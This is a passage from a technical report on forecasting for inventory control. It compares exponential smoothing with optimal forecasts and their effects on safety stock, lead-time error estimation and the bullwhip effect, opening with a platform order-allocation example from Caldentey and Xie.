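A small change in forecast error can still affect a firm's decisions. Caldentey and Xie give an example in which α = 0 is the best choice for every seller in an online marketplace. SES barely reduces the sellers' accuracy in this case, but the platform still loses 6.1% of its payoff.

Ten sellers offer the same product through the platform, which decides who gets each order. Total demand is i.i.d. with a mean of 15 units per period and a standard deviation of 5. Each seller either stores and ships its own goods or pays the platform to do so. The platform ships more cheaply than the sellers but charges more for storage. A seller that needs a lot of safety stock may therefore prefer its own warehouse.

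The platform earns money on every unit that sellers store with it, so it benefits when they hold more safety stock, as long as they don't leave its warehouse. If it divides all orders equally, each seller has a root MSFE of 0.5, and all ten use its warehouse. It can raise that error without changing anyone's average sales. After a period of high total demand, it sends extra orders to half of the sellers and fewer to the other half, and after a period of low demand it does the opposite. With total demand's shocks scaled to a variance of 1, each seller's demand becomes

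demand = 1.5 ± 8.87 × last shock + 0.5 × shock

The sign is plus for five sellers and minus for the other five. This is MA(1) demand and, like the snack shop's, it isn't invertible. The sellers' optimal root MSFE is therefore the larger coefficient, 8.87, almost 18 times its value under an equal split. The platform picks this coefficient because it gives the highest payoff, 372.45 per period compared with 293.78 under the equal split. Three sellers close to the city move to their own warehouses, but the seven that stay with the platform hold a total of 52.73 units of safety stock there, up from 4.39 for all ten.

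Suppose the sellers forecast with SES. Since demand is MA(1), their best α is 0, and their MSFE is the variance of their demand, 8.87² + 0.5² = 78.9, for a root MSFE of 8.88. Optimal forecasts would reduce the MSFE by only 0.3%, and a seller would find it hard to achieve even that. Neighboring periods have a correlation of just 0.056 or −0.056, and estimating one more parameter from 52 periods of data adds about 2% to the MSFE.

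The rise from 8.87 to 8.88 is still enough to make seller 1 leave the platform's warehouse. The platform's payoff has three parts: a commission of 225 per period that doesn't depend on where the goods are stored, 6 for every seller that uses its warehouse, and 2 for every unit of safety stock held there. As the root MSFE rises, safety stock rises in proportion and the payoff rises with it, until some seller finds its own warehouse cheaper and the payoff drops suddenly. The best root MSFE for the platform is therefore either one at which some seller is just about to leave or the highest one at which all the sellers are still willing to trade.

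In this example that seller is seller 1. At 8.87 it is indifferent between the two warehouses, so any increase makes it switch. Seller 1 loses almost nothing by switching, but the platform loses 6 in fees and about 17 in storage income, because the safety stock in its warehouse falls from 52.73 to 44.35 units. The remaining six sellers together hold less than a tenth of a unit more than before. The payoff falls to 349.70.

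The platform could avoid this loss if it knew how the sellers forecast. If it aimed for an optimal root MSFE of 8.86, SES with α = 0 would raise the root MSFE to 8.87, and seller 1 would stay. Caldentey and Xie recommend that platforms find out which forecasting rules their sellers use, keep some distance from switching points, or help sellers to forecast. Keeping some distance seems the most robust advice, since the sellers' errors will exceed 8.87 for other reasons too. For example, a seller that estimates its mean demand from 52 periods of sales has a root MSFE of about 9.0.

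An ordinary smoothing constant would also make the sellers' errors unequal. Caldentey and Xie require the platform to treat sellers neutrally, meaning that all have the same average demand and the same root MSFE. If the sellers used SES with α = 0.2, the root MSFE would be 9.31 for the five whose demand is positively autocorrelated and 9.42 for the other five. An allocation that is neutral for optimal forecasters can therefore be slightly unfair to sellers who use a simple rule.

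The example illustrates a mechanism, but no platform could carry out this allocation. If total demand was 20 units in the last period, the rule assigns about 10 units to each of five sellers and about −7 to each of the other five. Demand for each seller has a mean of 1.5 units and a standard deviation of 8.88, so under the normal distribution it is negative in 43% of periods.

Caldentey and Xie use the variability of US retail sales to discuss how far a platform could go before negative demand became a problem. For i.i.d. total demand, a seller's chance of negative demand stays below 5% if the root MSFE is at most about 7 times the equal-split value for furniture and 3 times for electronics. The multiple in the example is almost 18. The sellers' forecasting method matters more at the smaller multiples. At a multiple of m, the best SES multiplies the MSFE by 1 + 1/m², which raises the root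 MSFE by about 1% for furniture and 5% for electronics, compared with 0.16% in the example.

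## Safety stock when one period of demand must be covered

A shop that restocks every week has to cover one week of demand, so the one-step forecast error alone determines its safety stock. It also determines the cost of leftovers and shortages.

### Stock and cost grow at the same rate

Under the order-up-to rule, the shop starts each week with its forecast plus its safety stock. After the week's sales it has

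stock left = safety stock − forecast error

where a negative result is demand that the shop still owes its customers. Hosoda and Disney (2009), in *Impact of market demand mis-specification on a two-level supply chain*, point out that this kind of relation holds whatever the forecasting method. End-of-week stock therefore varies exactly as much as the forecast errors do. Simulations in *Impact of forecasting methods on variance ratio in order-up-to level policy* show the effect, with more variable inventory under exponential smoothing than under minimum-MSFE forecasts.

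Since safety stock is z × root MSFE, dividing by the root MSFE gives

stock left / root MSFE = z − (forecast error / root MSFE)

If the errors are normal with mean zero, the last term has a standard normal distribution for every forecasting rule. A rule with a 10% larger root MSFE therefore produces 10% more leftovers and 10% more shortages on average. Let b again be the cost of being one unit short and h the cost of one unit left over. With the cost-minimizing z,

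expected cost per period = root MSFE × (b + h) × height of the standard normal curve at z

Hsieh and colleagues prove this in a slightly different form, with one formula for the optimal forecast and one for SES. The formulas differ only in the root MSFE, so the ratio of the expected costs, like the ratio of the safety stocks, is the square root of the inflation.

In this example, weekly demand for an item has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. With the earlier costs of $19 a unit for a shortage and $1 for a leftover, the best service level is 95% and the expected cost is 2.06 × root MSFE. The table compares the optimal predictor, SES with α = 0.2 and the naive forecast for three kinds of demand, all with the same standard deviation.

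| Demand | Forecast | Root MSFE | Safety stock | Weekly cost | Excess over optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I.i.d. | Optimal | 20.0 | 32.9 | $41.3 | |
| I.i.d. | SES | 21.1 | 34.7 | $43.5 | 5% |
| I.i.d. | Naive | 28.3 | 46.5 | $58.3 | 41% |
| AR(1), φ = 0.5 | Optimal | 17.3 | 28.5 | $35.7 | |
| AR(1), φ = 0.5 | SES | 19.2 | 31.7 | $39.7 | 11% |
| AR(1), φ = 0.5 | Naive | 20.0 | 32.9 | $41.3 | 15% |
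| AR(1), φ = −0.5 | Optimal | 17.3 | 28.5 | $35.7 | |
| AR(1), φ = −0.5 | SES | 21.8 | 35.9 | $45.0 | 26% |
| AR(1), φ = −0.5 | Naive | 34.6 | 57.0 | $71.5 | 100% |

A constant forecast of 100 needs 32.9 units of safety stock in all three cases. SES needs less only when φ = 0.5, and its reduction there is less than a third of what the optimal predictor achieves.

### Measuring the errors or measuring the demand

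The table assumes that the planner knows how large the forecast errors are. A planner who uses SES with α = 0.2 on the i.i.d. item and measures the forecast errors holds 34.7 units of safety stock. A planner who uses the same forecasts but multiplies z by the standard deviation of demand, as some textbooks suggest, holds 32.9. The smaller stock would be the right amount if the planner knew the true mean, but SES only estimates it.

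Prak and colleagues calculate how much a planner like Ben would have to add to his safety stock. For one period and i.i.d. demand, the increase is 3% for α = 0.1, 5% for α = 0.2, 8% for α = 0.3 and 41% for the naive forecast. Without the increase, Ben's service level with α = 0.2 is 94.1% instead of 95%, or about one extra stockout every two years. With the naive forecast, his service level would be 87.8%.

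Ben's mistake is surprisingly cheap. His expected cost is $43.6 a week, only about 16 cents more than Ana's, because the cost curve is almost flat near its minimum. Both pay over $2 a week more than a planner with the optimal forecast. Ana pays most of it for extra leftovers and Ben nearly all of it for extra shortages. A firm that saw only its stock levels might conclude that SES cost Ben nothing. (With the naive forecast the mistake is no longer small, since the cost would rise from $58.3 to $67.1.)

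When demand is autocorrelated, the standard deviation of demand can also be larger than that of the forecast error. With φ = 0.5 and SES, Ben's 32.9 units give 95.6% service, slightly above his target. If he switched to the optimal predictor but kept his formula, he would hold the same stock and service would rise to 97.1%. With φ = −0.5 and SES, service is 93.4%, below his target.

### Average service and service in a particular week

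Ana reaches 95% on average, but not in every week, because her SES forecast wanders around the true mean. Hsieh and colleagues give the probability of meeting demand, given the demand history, as

service this week = Φ((SES forecast − optimal forecast + safety stock) / optimal root MSFE)

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. For Ana's item the optimal forecast is always 100 and the optimal root MSFE is 20. If her SES forecast happens to be 100, she has a 96% chance of meeting demand. If it is 110 she has a 99% chance, and if it is 90 only an 89% chance. Her forecast has a standard deviation of 6.7, so a forecast of 90 is nothing unusual.

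She can see this in her records if she sorts the weeks by forecast. She runs out in 7.5% of weeks when the forecast is below 100 and in 2.5% when it is above 100. Periods of poor service also last a while, because on average the forecast moves only a fifth of the way back to the mean each week.

Hsieh and colleagues simulated a more extreme case, with φ = −0.8. For each of 1,000 demand histories, they drew 10,000 possible values of the next period's demand and averaged the retailer's costs. Average cost plotted against service formed a U with its minimum at the 90% target, so costs were also higher for histories that led to too much service.

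Service varies so much because SES raises its forecast when demand is likely to fall and lowers it when demand is likely to rise. With α = 0.2, the formula gives a service level of 99% in a typical period, but less than 90% in about a quarter of periods and 65% or less in one period in ten.

A larger z is a poor remedy because it also raises service in weeks that already have too much stock. With the optimal predictor, the forecast gap is zero and the service level is exactly on target in every period.

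### A retailer that has to learn its demand

Ana's costs are based on a stable demand process and a long history. Kim and Ryan (2003), in *The cost impact of using simple forecasting techniques in a supply chain*, study a retailer that does not know its exact demand distribution and has to forecast from the data it has observed. They extend the newsvendor model, the standard one-period model that balances leftovers against shortages, to estimate the value of the observed data and the cost of forecasting from them suboptimally. Exponential smoothing is their worked example.

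According to Hosoda and Disney, Kim and Ryan assume AR(1) demand and report that the retailer's cost sometimes follows "strange and unexpected" patterns. The square-root rule may explain part of these patterns. With α = 0.2, SES raises the retailer's cost by 84% at φ = −0.8, by only 5% at φ = 0.125 and by 31% at φ = 0.8. The excess cost is therefore not smallest when demand is i.i.d., and it does not rise steadily as autocorrelation strengthens.

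Hosoda and Disney look at a different mistake. Their retailer does fit a model, but the wrong one. True demand follows

deviation = φ × last deviation + shock − θ × last shock

and the retailer believes that it is AR(1). They prove that this can never reduce the retailer's own inventory cost. But the increase is tiny if the retailer picks the AR(1) coefficient that minimizes its forecast errors. In their examples, with θ = 0.1 or −0.1 and a horizon of five periods, it is below 1%.

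When safety stock covers one period of demand, with φ = 0.7 and θ = 0.1, the best AR(1) forecast needs 0.2% more safety stock than the optimal predictor, while SES with α = 0.2 needs 16% more. For this item, a roughly correct model with a well-chosen coefficient would do almost as well as the true model.

### Estimating the size of the error

No firm observes its MSFE directly. Van Hezewijk, Dellaert and van Jaarsveld (2023), in *On non-negative auto-correlated integer demand processes*, note that point forecasts are not enough for stock decisions, and that standard inventory textbooks recommend smoothing the squared errors in the same way as demand:

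new MSFE estimate = γ × latest squared error + (1 − γ) × old estimate

The constant γ lies between 0 and 1, and a larger value makes the safety stock fluctuate more. If the errors are independent and normal, γ = 0.1 gives a root MSFE that is typically about 16% too high or too low. This lowers the average service level from 95% to about 94.2% and raises the expected cost by roughly 4%, almost as much as SES with α = 0.2 does on i.i.d. demand. *Beyond recency and magnitude* (2026) describes the constant by its half-life, the time after which an error has lost half its weight. A half-life of 52 weeks corresponds to γ of about 0.013 and reduces the typical deviation to 6%.

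Some firms use the *mean absolute deviation* (MAD), the average size of the errors without their signs. For normal errors, the standard deviation is the MAD times √(π/2), or 1.2533. OpEx Society's *Should Safety Stock Include Demand Forecast Error?* uses this factor in a common formula for safety stock. In the first shop's six invented weeks, the constant forecast had a root MSFE of 8, but its MAD was 7.7, which converts to a standard deviation of 9.6. The two figures differ because the errors were all of similar size, whereas normal errors include many small ones and a few large ones.

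If the errors weren't normal, the disagreement would persist even with more data. Trapero, Cardós and Kourentzes (2018), in *Empirical safety stock estimation based on kernel and GARCH models*, therefore prefer the mean squared error, because the factor for the MAD depends on the distribution and the wrong factor can leave a firm with too little stock. For errors with the long right tail of an exponential distribution, for example, the correct factor is 1.36.

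Even with the right formula, a short history gives an uncertain estimate of the variance. Prak and colleagues correct for this when demand is normal and i.i.d. and the forecast is a moving average of the last M periods. The planner estimates the variance from the same M periods and takes the safety factor from Student's t-distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom instead of the normal distribution. With M = 12 and a 95% target, the factor is 1.80 instead of 1.645. A planner who keeps 1.645 gets a service level of about 93.6%. With a year of weekly data, the service level is 94.7%, so the difference is negligible. Their formula does not apply to SES, for which they suggest simulation.

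A planner with a long record of forecast errors can also set safety stock without the standard deviation or z. For 95% service, the safety stock is the 95th percentile of those errors. This method needs a lot of data, especially for high service targets. With n comparable past errors, the next one exceeds the largest of them with probability 1/(n + 1). A planner with 25 errors therefore can't get beyond about 96% service this way, and 99% takes at least 99 errors.

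Trapero and colleagues found this weakness in their simulations. The smallest simulations had 50 periods of normally distributed demand, with 25 of them used to estimate the errors. In these, the percentile method fell well short of a 99% target. A *kernel* estimate, which replaces each past error with a small hump and adds the humps into a smooth curve, gave slightly more service than the target. SES and related methods that assume normality came close to the targets, as expected with normal data.

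### Skewed errors

Promotions and occasional bulk orders produce a few very large positive errors. The normal distribution then gives a z that is too low or too high, depending on the target. The table shows this for errors with an exponential distribution, shifted so that its mean is zero.

| Target service | Normal z | z that reaches the target | Service with the normal z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.04 | 0.90 | 87.0% |
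| 90% | 1.28 | 1.30 | 89.8% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 2.00 | 92.9% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 3.61 | 96.4% |

The mistake hardly matters at a 90% target. At 99%, the firm runs out more than three times as often as intended and would need 55% more safety stock to reach its target, compared with the 5% that SES adds on i.i.d. demand.

Trapero and colleagues found the same pattern with far more skewed simulated demand. Methods based on the normal distribution overshot low service targets and undershot high ones, while the kernel and percentile methods stayed closer to the targets.

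The square-root rule is also approximate when demand is skewed. An SES error is a new demand figure minus an average of old ones, and subtracting that average makes the error somewhat less skewed than demand. Two forecasting rules can have errors with differently shaped distributions, so they need slightly different values of z.

### Errors whose variance changes

Suppose that an item alternates between calm periods, when its forecast errors have a standard deviation of 25, and volatile ones, when they have a standard deviation of 50, each half of the time. A planner who pools all the errors gets a root MSFE of 39.5 and holds 65 units for a 95% target. The average service level is 94.9%, close to the target, but it is 99.5% in calm periods and 90.3% in volatile ones.

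Smoothing the squared errors helps, because the estimate rises after a few large errors. The planner has to choose between a small γ, which reacts too late, and a large one, which makes the safety stock jump about even when nothing has changed. Trapero and colleagues test a more flexible version, the GARCH model that economists use for financial volatility:

next variance = constant + a₁ × latest squared error + b₁ × present variance

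Ordinary smoothing is the special case where the constant is zero and a₁ + b₁ = 1. If the constant is positive and a₁ + b₁ is below 1, the estimate gradually returns to a normal level after a shock.

In one simulated run with volatility of this kind and a 95% target, the GARCH and kernel methods had about the same number of stockouts in the volatile periods. But the kernel method's safety stock could not adapt to the changing volatility, so its stockouts left far more demand unmet, and it held more stock than necessary in calm periods.

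Errors may also grow with the forecast, since an item usually has larger errors when it sells 1,000 a week than when it sells 100. *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and heavy-tailed forecast errors* (2026) therefore scales the error distribution with the forecast, then sets the safety stock to reach a target fill rate.

Real forecast errors often violate the textbook assumptions of normality and constant variance. Trapero and colleagues used SES to forecast weekly sales of 229 household and personal care products from a British manufacturer. At a horizon of one week, they rejected normality of the errors for 88% of the products and constant variance for about 28%. The kernel method came closer than the other methods to most of the service targets. At the 99% target it also left the least demand unmet, but it needed more safety stock.

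## Safety stock over a lead time of several periods

If a supplier takes three weeks to deliver, an order that a shop places at the end of this week arrives at the end of week 3, and the next one arrives at the end of week 4. This week's order must therefore cover demand in weeks 1 to 4. The number of periods one order must cover is the *protection interval* L. For a shop that orders every period, it is the delivery time plus one.

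SES gives the same forecast for every future period, so the order-up-to level becomes

S = L × forecast + z × root MSFE of the total

When the lead time is L periods, the total error is demand over all L periods minus L times the forecast. Safety stock and expected cost are still proportional to the root mean squared value of this error, but that value can no longer be calculated from the one-step MSFE alone.

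### The same mistake in every period

Take an item with i.i.d. demand, a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Suppose the SES forecast happens to be 106. It is then 6 units too high for every week of the interval, or 24 units over four weeks. The random ups and downs of demand partly cancel over four weeks, but this mistake does not:

total error = (sum of L deviations of demand from μ) + L × (μ − forecast)

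The first part depends only on future demand and the second only on past demand, so for i.i.d. demand they are independent and their variances add up:

**MSFE of the total = Lσ² + L² × variance of forecast**

Syntetos and Teunter (2014), in *On the calculation of safety stocks*, split the last term into two parts. The first, L × variance of forecast, is already included in the variance of the one-step errors. The second, L(L − 1) × variance of forecast, comes from the covariance between errors in different periods of the interval.

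The variance of the forecast is σ²α/(2 − α) for SES and σ²/M for a moving average. Compared with a firm that knows the mean, a firm that uses these rules needs more safety stock by a factor of

√(1 + Lα/(2 − α)) for SES and √(1 + L/M) for a moving average

With α = 0.2 and L = 4, the factor is 1.20, compared with 1.05 for one period, so the item above needs 79 units of safety stock for 95% service instead of 66. At L = 9 the factor reaches 1.41, because the error in the estimated mean contributes as much variance as demand itself. For much longer lead times, safety stock grows almost in proportion to L.

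For SES, the correlation between the errors in any two periods of the interval is only α/2, or 0.1 here. It still matters because the interval contains many pairs of periods, 6 for L = 4 and 21 for L = 7.

This positive correlation appears only between errors in different weeks that come from the same forecast. A planner will not find it in a log of one-step errors, because SES updates the forecast before each week's error is measured. For i.i.d. demand, neighboring errors in that log have a correlation of −α/2.

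### Two common shortcuts

Many textbooks and software packages estimate the MSFE of the total as L × one-step MSFE. Others use L × demand variance, which leaves out the forecast's own variance altogether. Prak and colleagues calculate how much a firm has to add to its safety stock after taking either shortcut with i.i.d., normally distributed demand:

| Forecast | Added to L × one-step MSFE: L = 2 | L = 4 | L = 6 | Added to L × demand variance: L = 2 | L = 4 | L = 6 |
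|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SES, α = 0.1 | 2% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| SES, α = 0.2 | 5% | 14% | 22% | 11% | 20% | 29% |
| SES, α = 0.3 | 7% | 20% | 32% | 16% | 31% | 43% |
| 52-period average | 1% | 3% | 5% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 12-period average | 4% | 11% | 18% | 8% | 15% | 22% |
| 4-period average | 10% | 26% | 41% | 22% | 41% | 58% |
| Naive | 22% | 58% | 87% | 73% | 124% | 165% |

They also simulated an item with mean demand of 10, a standard deviation of 2, L = 4 and a 95% service target, running a million repetitions for each setting. With the naive forecast, service fell short of the target by up to 10 percentage points under the one-step shortcut and 17.5 points under the demand-variance shortcut. With an 8-period average, they report service of 92% and 89%, respectively.

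Those last two figures aren't quite comparable. With a known σ, their formulas give 92% and 91%. The demand-variance shortcut achieves the 89% when the planner also has to estimate σ from the same eight periods, and the one-step shortcut then achieves 90%.

As in the one-period case, a factor from Student's t-distribution replaces z when σ is estimated. With a 12-month average and L = 4, the demand-variance shortcut gives 91% service, and using this factor and correcting for correlated errors raises safety stock by 26% over the shortcut. Even with a year of weekly data, Prak and colleagues find about 20% more stockouts than the firm intended.

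Forecasting with SES instead of knowing the mean still adds more to the expected cost than using a shortcut to set the buffer. With the earlier costs of $19 for a shortage and $1 for a leftover, the item with a standard deviation of 20 has an expected cost of $82.5 per period if the firm knows the mean. SES with α = 0.2 and the correct buffer costs $99.2. The one-step shortcut raises that to $101.4 and the demand-variance shortcut to $103.5.

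A firm could avoid the problem by adding up its sales in blocks of L periods and forecasting the next block's total. But Prak and colleagues note that items with different delivery times need different block lengths, that the method can't handle delivery times that vary, and that the firm can't tell from block totals how far stock drops below the reorder level before it reacts.

### When demand is autocorrelated

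With autocorrelated demand, even the optimal predictor makes correlated errors. A shock in week 1 of the interval surprises the forecaster, and part of it carries over into weeks 2, 3 and 4. Marchena gives the resulting MSFE for any stationary demand with shock variance v and weights w₁, w₂ and so on:

optimal MSFE of the total = v × (1 + (1 + w₁)² + (1 + w₁ + w₂)² + …), with L terms

The 1 is the term for the last period's shock, which affects only one period of the interval. The largest term is usually for the first period's shock, which has the most time to carry over.

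The cough medicine has φ = 0.6 and v = 64. Over four weeks the bracket is 1 + 1.6² + 1.96² + 2.176², or 12.1, so the MSFE is 777 and the safety stock for 95% service is 46 units. The one-step shortcut uses 4 instead of 12.1 and gives only 26 units, enough for 83% service. For the washing powder, with a = −0.4, the bracket is only 2.08, so the shortcut sets safety stock 39% too high.

Sellers A1 and A2 in Caldentey and Xie's example need the same safety stock for one period, but sales tend to be lower at A1 and higher at A2 after high total demand. Marchena's formula, applied to the shocks that each seller can recover from its own sales, gives a four-period MSFE of 0.76 for A1 and 10.7 for A2. A2 therefore needs almost four times as much safety stock over four periods. In an extension of their model, Caldentey and Xie note that delivery times may differ between the platform's warehouse and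 the seller's own, so the same seller can have a different root MSFE at each warehouse.

For SES, Hsieh and colleagues derive the MSFE of the total when demand is AR(1). It equals the optimal MSFE plus the mean squared gap between the two total forecasts. They write the gap as a sum over past shocks, which simplifies to

mean squared gap / variance of demand = P² − 2αLP/(1 − c) + L² × α/(2 − α) × (1 + c)/(1 − c)

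where P = φ + φ² + … + φᴸ and c = (1 − α)φ. P² comes from the variance of the optimal forecast, the last term from the variance of the SES forecast, and the middle term from the covariance between them.

The table applies these formulas to an item with a standard deviation of 20, L = 4, α = 0.2 and a 95% target.

| Demand | Safety stock, optimal forecast | Safety stock, SES | Excess | SES with one-step shortcut | Service with shortcut |
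|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I.i.d. | 65.8 | 79.1 | 20% | 69.4 | 92.5% |
| AR(1), φ = 0.5 | 89.3 | 103.5 | 16% | 63.3 | 84.3% |
| AR(1), φ = −0.5 | 42.3 | 55.7 | 32% | 71.8 | 98.3% |

The excess was 5%, 11% and 26% for a single period, so a longer interval makes SES more expensive in all three cases.

It also makes SES harder to justify against a constant forecast. For one period, some positive α beats a constant forecast at the true mean if φ is greater than ⅓. For L periods the gap has to be smaller than P², which simplifies to

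P > L(1 + φ)/4

The threshold for φ rises with L, from ½ when L = 2 to 0.68 when L = 4 and 0.80 when L = 7. The optimal forecast returns towards the mean over the interval, whereas SES uses its latest estimate for every period. For the cough medicine, SES with α = 0.2 beats the constant forecast over one week. Over four weeks its MSFE is 1,051, compared with 947 for the constant forecast, and no other positive α beats the constant forecast either.

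### When SES costs ten times the optimum

Hsieh and colleagues report that a retailer's expected cost can be more than ten times as high with SES as with the optimal forecast. Their example uses α = 0.45 and a lead time of 6, which is L = 7 in this report's notation. For the cost to be ten times as high, the MSFE must be a hundred times as large. The table shows the cost as a multiple of the optimum for different values of φ.

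| φ | SES, α = 0.45 | SES, α = 0.2 | Constant forecast at the true mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.988 | 10 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| −0.95 | 5.1 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| −0.8 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| −0.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.02 |
| 0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.25 | 1.03 |
| 0.9 | 1.15 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The tenfold figure applies only when φ is below about −0.988, so that demand alternates almost perfectly between high and low weeks. Suppose this week's demand is 10 units above the mean. Relative to the mean, demand over the next seven weeks will be roughly −10, +10, −10, +10, −10, +10 and −10, which adds up to −10. The SES forecast alternates too, and is now about 3 units above the mean. Over seven weeks, the total forecast is therefore about 20 units above the mean, while total demand will be about 10 units below it. That makes the forecast about 30 units too high, and the forecast made the following week will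 be about 30 units too low.

Few items have a correlation of −0.99 between neighboring weeks, though a wholesaler with one large customer who orders every second week might see such a pattern. A planner would notice it on a graph. The i.i.d. row is more relevant to most firms. In that row, α = 0.45 raises cost by 74%, and a more usual α of 0.2 raises it by 33%.

### Measuring the total error directly

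The right correction to the one-step shortcut depends on the demand model, which most firms don't know. With α = 0.2 and L = 4, a firm that uses SES needs 14% more safety stock than the shortcut gives if demand is i.i.d., 63% more if demand is AR(1) with φ = 0.5, and 22% less if φ = −0.5. If the level of demand follows a random walk, as in Muth's model, SES is optimal, but the firm still needs 32% more.

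A planner can instead measure the error over the whole lead time. Each week, the planner records the forecast of total demand for the next L weeks, and once those weeks have passed, subtracts it from actual total demand. The planner can then use the root mean square of these *cumulative errors* directly in the safety stock formula, without assuming anything about the correlations.

Saoud, Kourentzes and Boylan (2021), in *Approximations for the Lead Time Variance*, compare this method with the one-step shortcut and with a method that measures the MSFE separately for forecasts one, two, three and more periods ahead and adds up the results. Adding up the separate MSFEs allows for larger errors at longer horizons but ignores the correlations between those errors.

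The simulations covered three stationary and three nonstationary kinds of demand. Each case had 500 runs of 400 periods, and the comparison used the last 100 periods of each run. The forecaster knew the true model in some runs and fitted a deliberately wrong one in others. The table shows how many percentage points service was from a 95% target with the wrong model.

| Estimate of the error | Stationary, L = 3 | Stationary, L = 6 | Nonstationary, L = 3 | Nonstationary, L = 6 |
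|---|---|---|---|---|
| L × one-step MSFE | −8.8 | −8.1 | −23.3 | −24.1 |
| Sum of the MSFEs for each horizon | −8.1 | −7.2 | −21.8 | −21.9 |
| Cumulative errors | −1.1 | +0.6 | −7.9 | −6.4 |

Even with the true model known, the one-step shortcut missed the service target by 6.9 points for stationary demand with L = 3. Using cumulative errors gave about 5 points too much service at low targets for stationary demand with L = 6.

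The improvement comes from holding more stock. When Saoud and colleagues plotted lost sales against excess inventory, no method was better on both. A firm using the one-step shortcut could get the same result by raising z, if it knew by how much. All the model parameters in the simulations were between 0 and 1, so no items had a negative φ, for which the shortcut sets safety stock too high.

The pattern was similar in 111 real daily sales series for dairy and cheese products from an American retailer. All three methods tended to exceed the 85% service target, probably because promotions inflated the estimated errors. At the 95% target, the method using cumulative errors came very close, and the other two fell short.

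Babai, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting of lead-time demand variance*, extend the comparison to SES with random delivery times. They find that adding up the per-period error variances does worst when demand has strong positive autocorrelation, but can do best when autocorrelation is negative. Their accuracy test compares each estimate with the variance of demand over the lead time, which is the wrong benchmark for safety stock because it leaves out forecast error. In their cost comparison, which is more useful, cumulative errors gave the lowest cost over the widest range of demand parameters, and their advantage grew with the lead time. Of 1,798 products at a European supermarket, 91 fitted the type of demand model in the study, and these had parameters for which cumulative errors or block forecasts do best.

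Using cumulative errors takes more data than the one-step shortcut. A year of weekly sales contains 49 four-week windows, but they overlap, and only 13 are separate. For normal i.i.d. demand, the resulting root MSFE is typically about 17% too high or too low, compared with 10% for a root MSFE from 52 one-step errors. With α = 0.2, the one-step shortcut is 12% too low on average, so a year of data isn't enough to make cumulative errors clearly better for such an item, and Prak's correction is a better choice. Saoud and colleagues warn that cumulative errors may do more harm than good for new products.

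### Recent practice

The square-root scaling used in the one-step shortcut is still in use. *Accuracy Is Not Service* (2026), a benchmark for items with irregular demand, multiplies each forecaster's estimate of dispersion per period by the square root of a seven-month protection interval (six months for delivery and one for the review period). If the forecast were a 12-month average of i.i.d. demand and the dispersion its one-step root MSFE, the buffer would need to be 21% larger than this rule gives. By contrast, *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), the report on the winning entry in the VN2 contest for retail ordering, warns that errors over the lead time can be positively correlated even when demand is only weakly autocorrelated.

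Newer forecasting software often gives a percentile for each future period, and adding these up leads to the opposite mistake, too much safety stock. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025), on large forecasting models trained on many series, points out that a percentile of a total is not the sum of the percentiles. For the i.i.d. item with a known mean, adding four weekly 95th percentiles gives a buffer of 132 units when 66 are enough, because demand is rarely that high in all four weeks. The remedy is to simulate many paths of demand, add up each path, and take the percentile of the totals.

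In *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and non-normal forecast errors*, Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña (2026) tested cumulative errors at a consumer-goods company that had been using the one-step shortcut. Production plans there are fixed four weeks ahead, so each cumulative error covers weeks 4 to 7 after the forecast. For half of the 153 items, weekly errors had strong positive autocorrelation, averaging 0.35 at lag 1. If errors within a four-week window had the same lag-1 correlation, fading at longer lags as in an AR(1) series, these items would need 29% more safety stock than the shortcut gives.

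Yet in a simulation of 2025, the new method cut average inventory by 9.9%. The share of demand that the company met from stock rose from 96.7% to 97.4%, still below its 98% target, but the share of weeks without a stockout fell from 96.1% to 95.3%. Allowing for positive correlation should raise safety stock, so the reduction must have come from the method's other changes, which were to the shape of the error distribution, the service target and how the buffer varies with the forecast. Fernández-Palacios and colleagues separately tested some of these changes, but not the cumulative errors.

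## How a retailer's smoothing changes its supplier's safety stock

A retailer that forecasts with SES needs extra safety stock, and its supplier may too, because the retailer's order changes every time it revises its forecast.

At the end of each period, the retailer restocks to its order-up-to level. If that level never changed, each order would simply replace what customers had just bought. If the level has risen, the order also includes the rise. The safety stock is constant, so the level changes only with the forecast of total demand over the protection interval, which is L × forecast under SES. Since SES moves its forecast by α times the latest error,

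**order = latest demand + αL × latest forecast error**

With α = 0.2 and L = 4, the retailer adds 80% of every forecast error to its order. The table applies this to the shop's six invented weeks.

| Week | Demand | SES error | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 | +6.0 | 110.8 |
| 2 | 91 | −10.2 | 82.8 |
| 3 | 111 | +11.8 | 120.5 |
| 4 | 96 | −5.5 | 91.6 |
| 5 | 109 | +8.6 | 115.9 |
| 6 | 93 | −9.1 | 85.7 |

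Customers bought between 91 and 111 units a week, but the supplier received weekly orders for between 83 and 120. The variance of the orders was 3.6 times the variance of demand.

### The bullwhip effect

Supply chain researchers use the term *bullwhip effect* when a firm's orders vary more than the demand it serves. Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, trace the name to executives at Procter & Gamble, who noticed that parents bought Pampers diapers at a fairly constant rate while retailers' orders swung widely and wholesalers' orders swung even more. The usual measure is the variance of orders divided by the variance of demand. Petropoulos and colleagues report a ratio of 7.68 for a British dairy product. Forecasting is one cause, but firms also order in large batches, stock up during price promotions and inflate their orders when they expect a shortage.

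For i.i.d. demand under SES, the ratio takes a few lines to derive. The forecast error is demand minus forecast, so

order = (1 + αL) × latest demand − αL × old forecast

The old forecast contains only earlier demand, so the two terms are independent. Demand has variance σ² and the forecast has variance σ²α/(2 − α). Squaring the coefficients and adding gives

**order variance / demand variance = 1 + 2Lα + 2L²α²/(2 − α)**

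At α = 0.2, the ratio of order variance to demand variance is 1.4 for L = 1, 3.3 for L = 4 and 6.0 for L = 7. With the optimal forecast, the ratio is 1 for every L, because the forecast is always the mean and each order equals the latest demand. Boute and Lambrecht call this a "chase sales policy" in *Exploring the bullwhip effect by means of spreadsheet simulation*.

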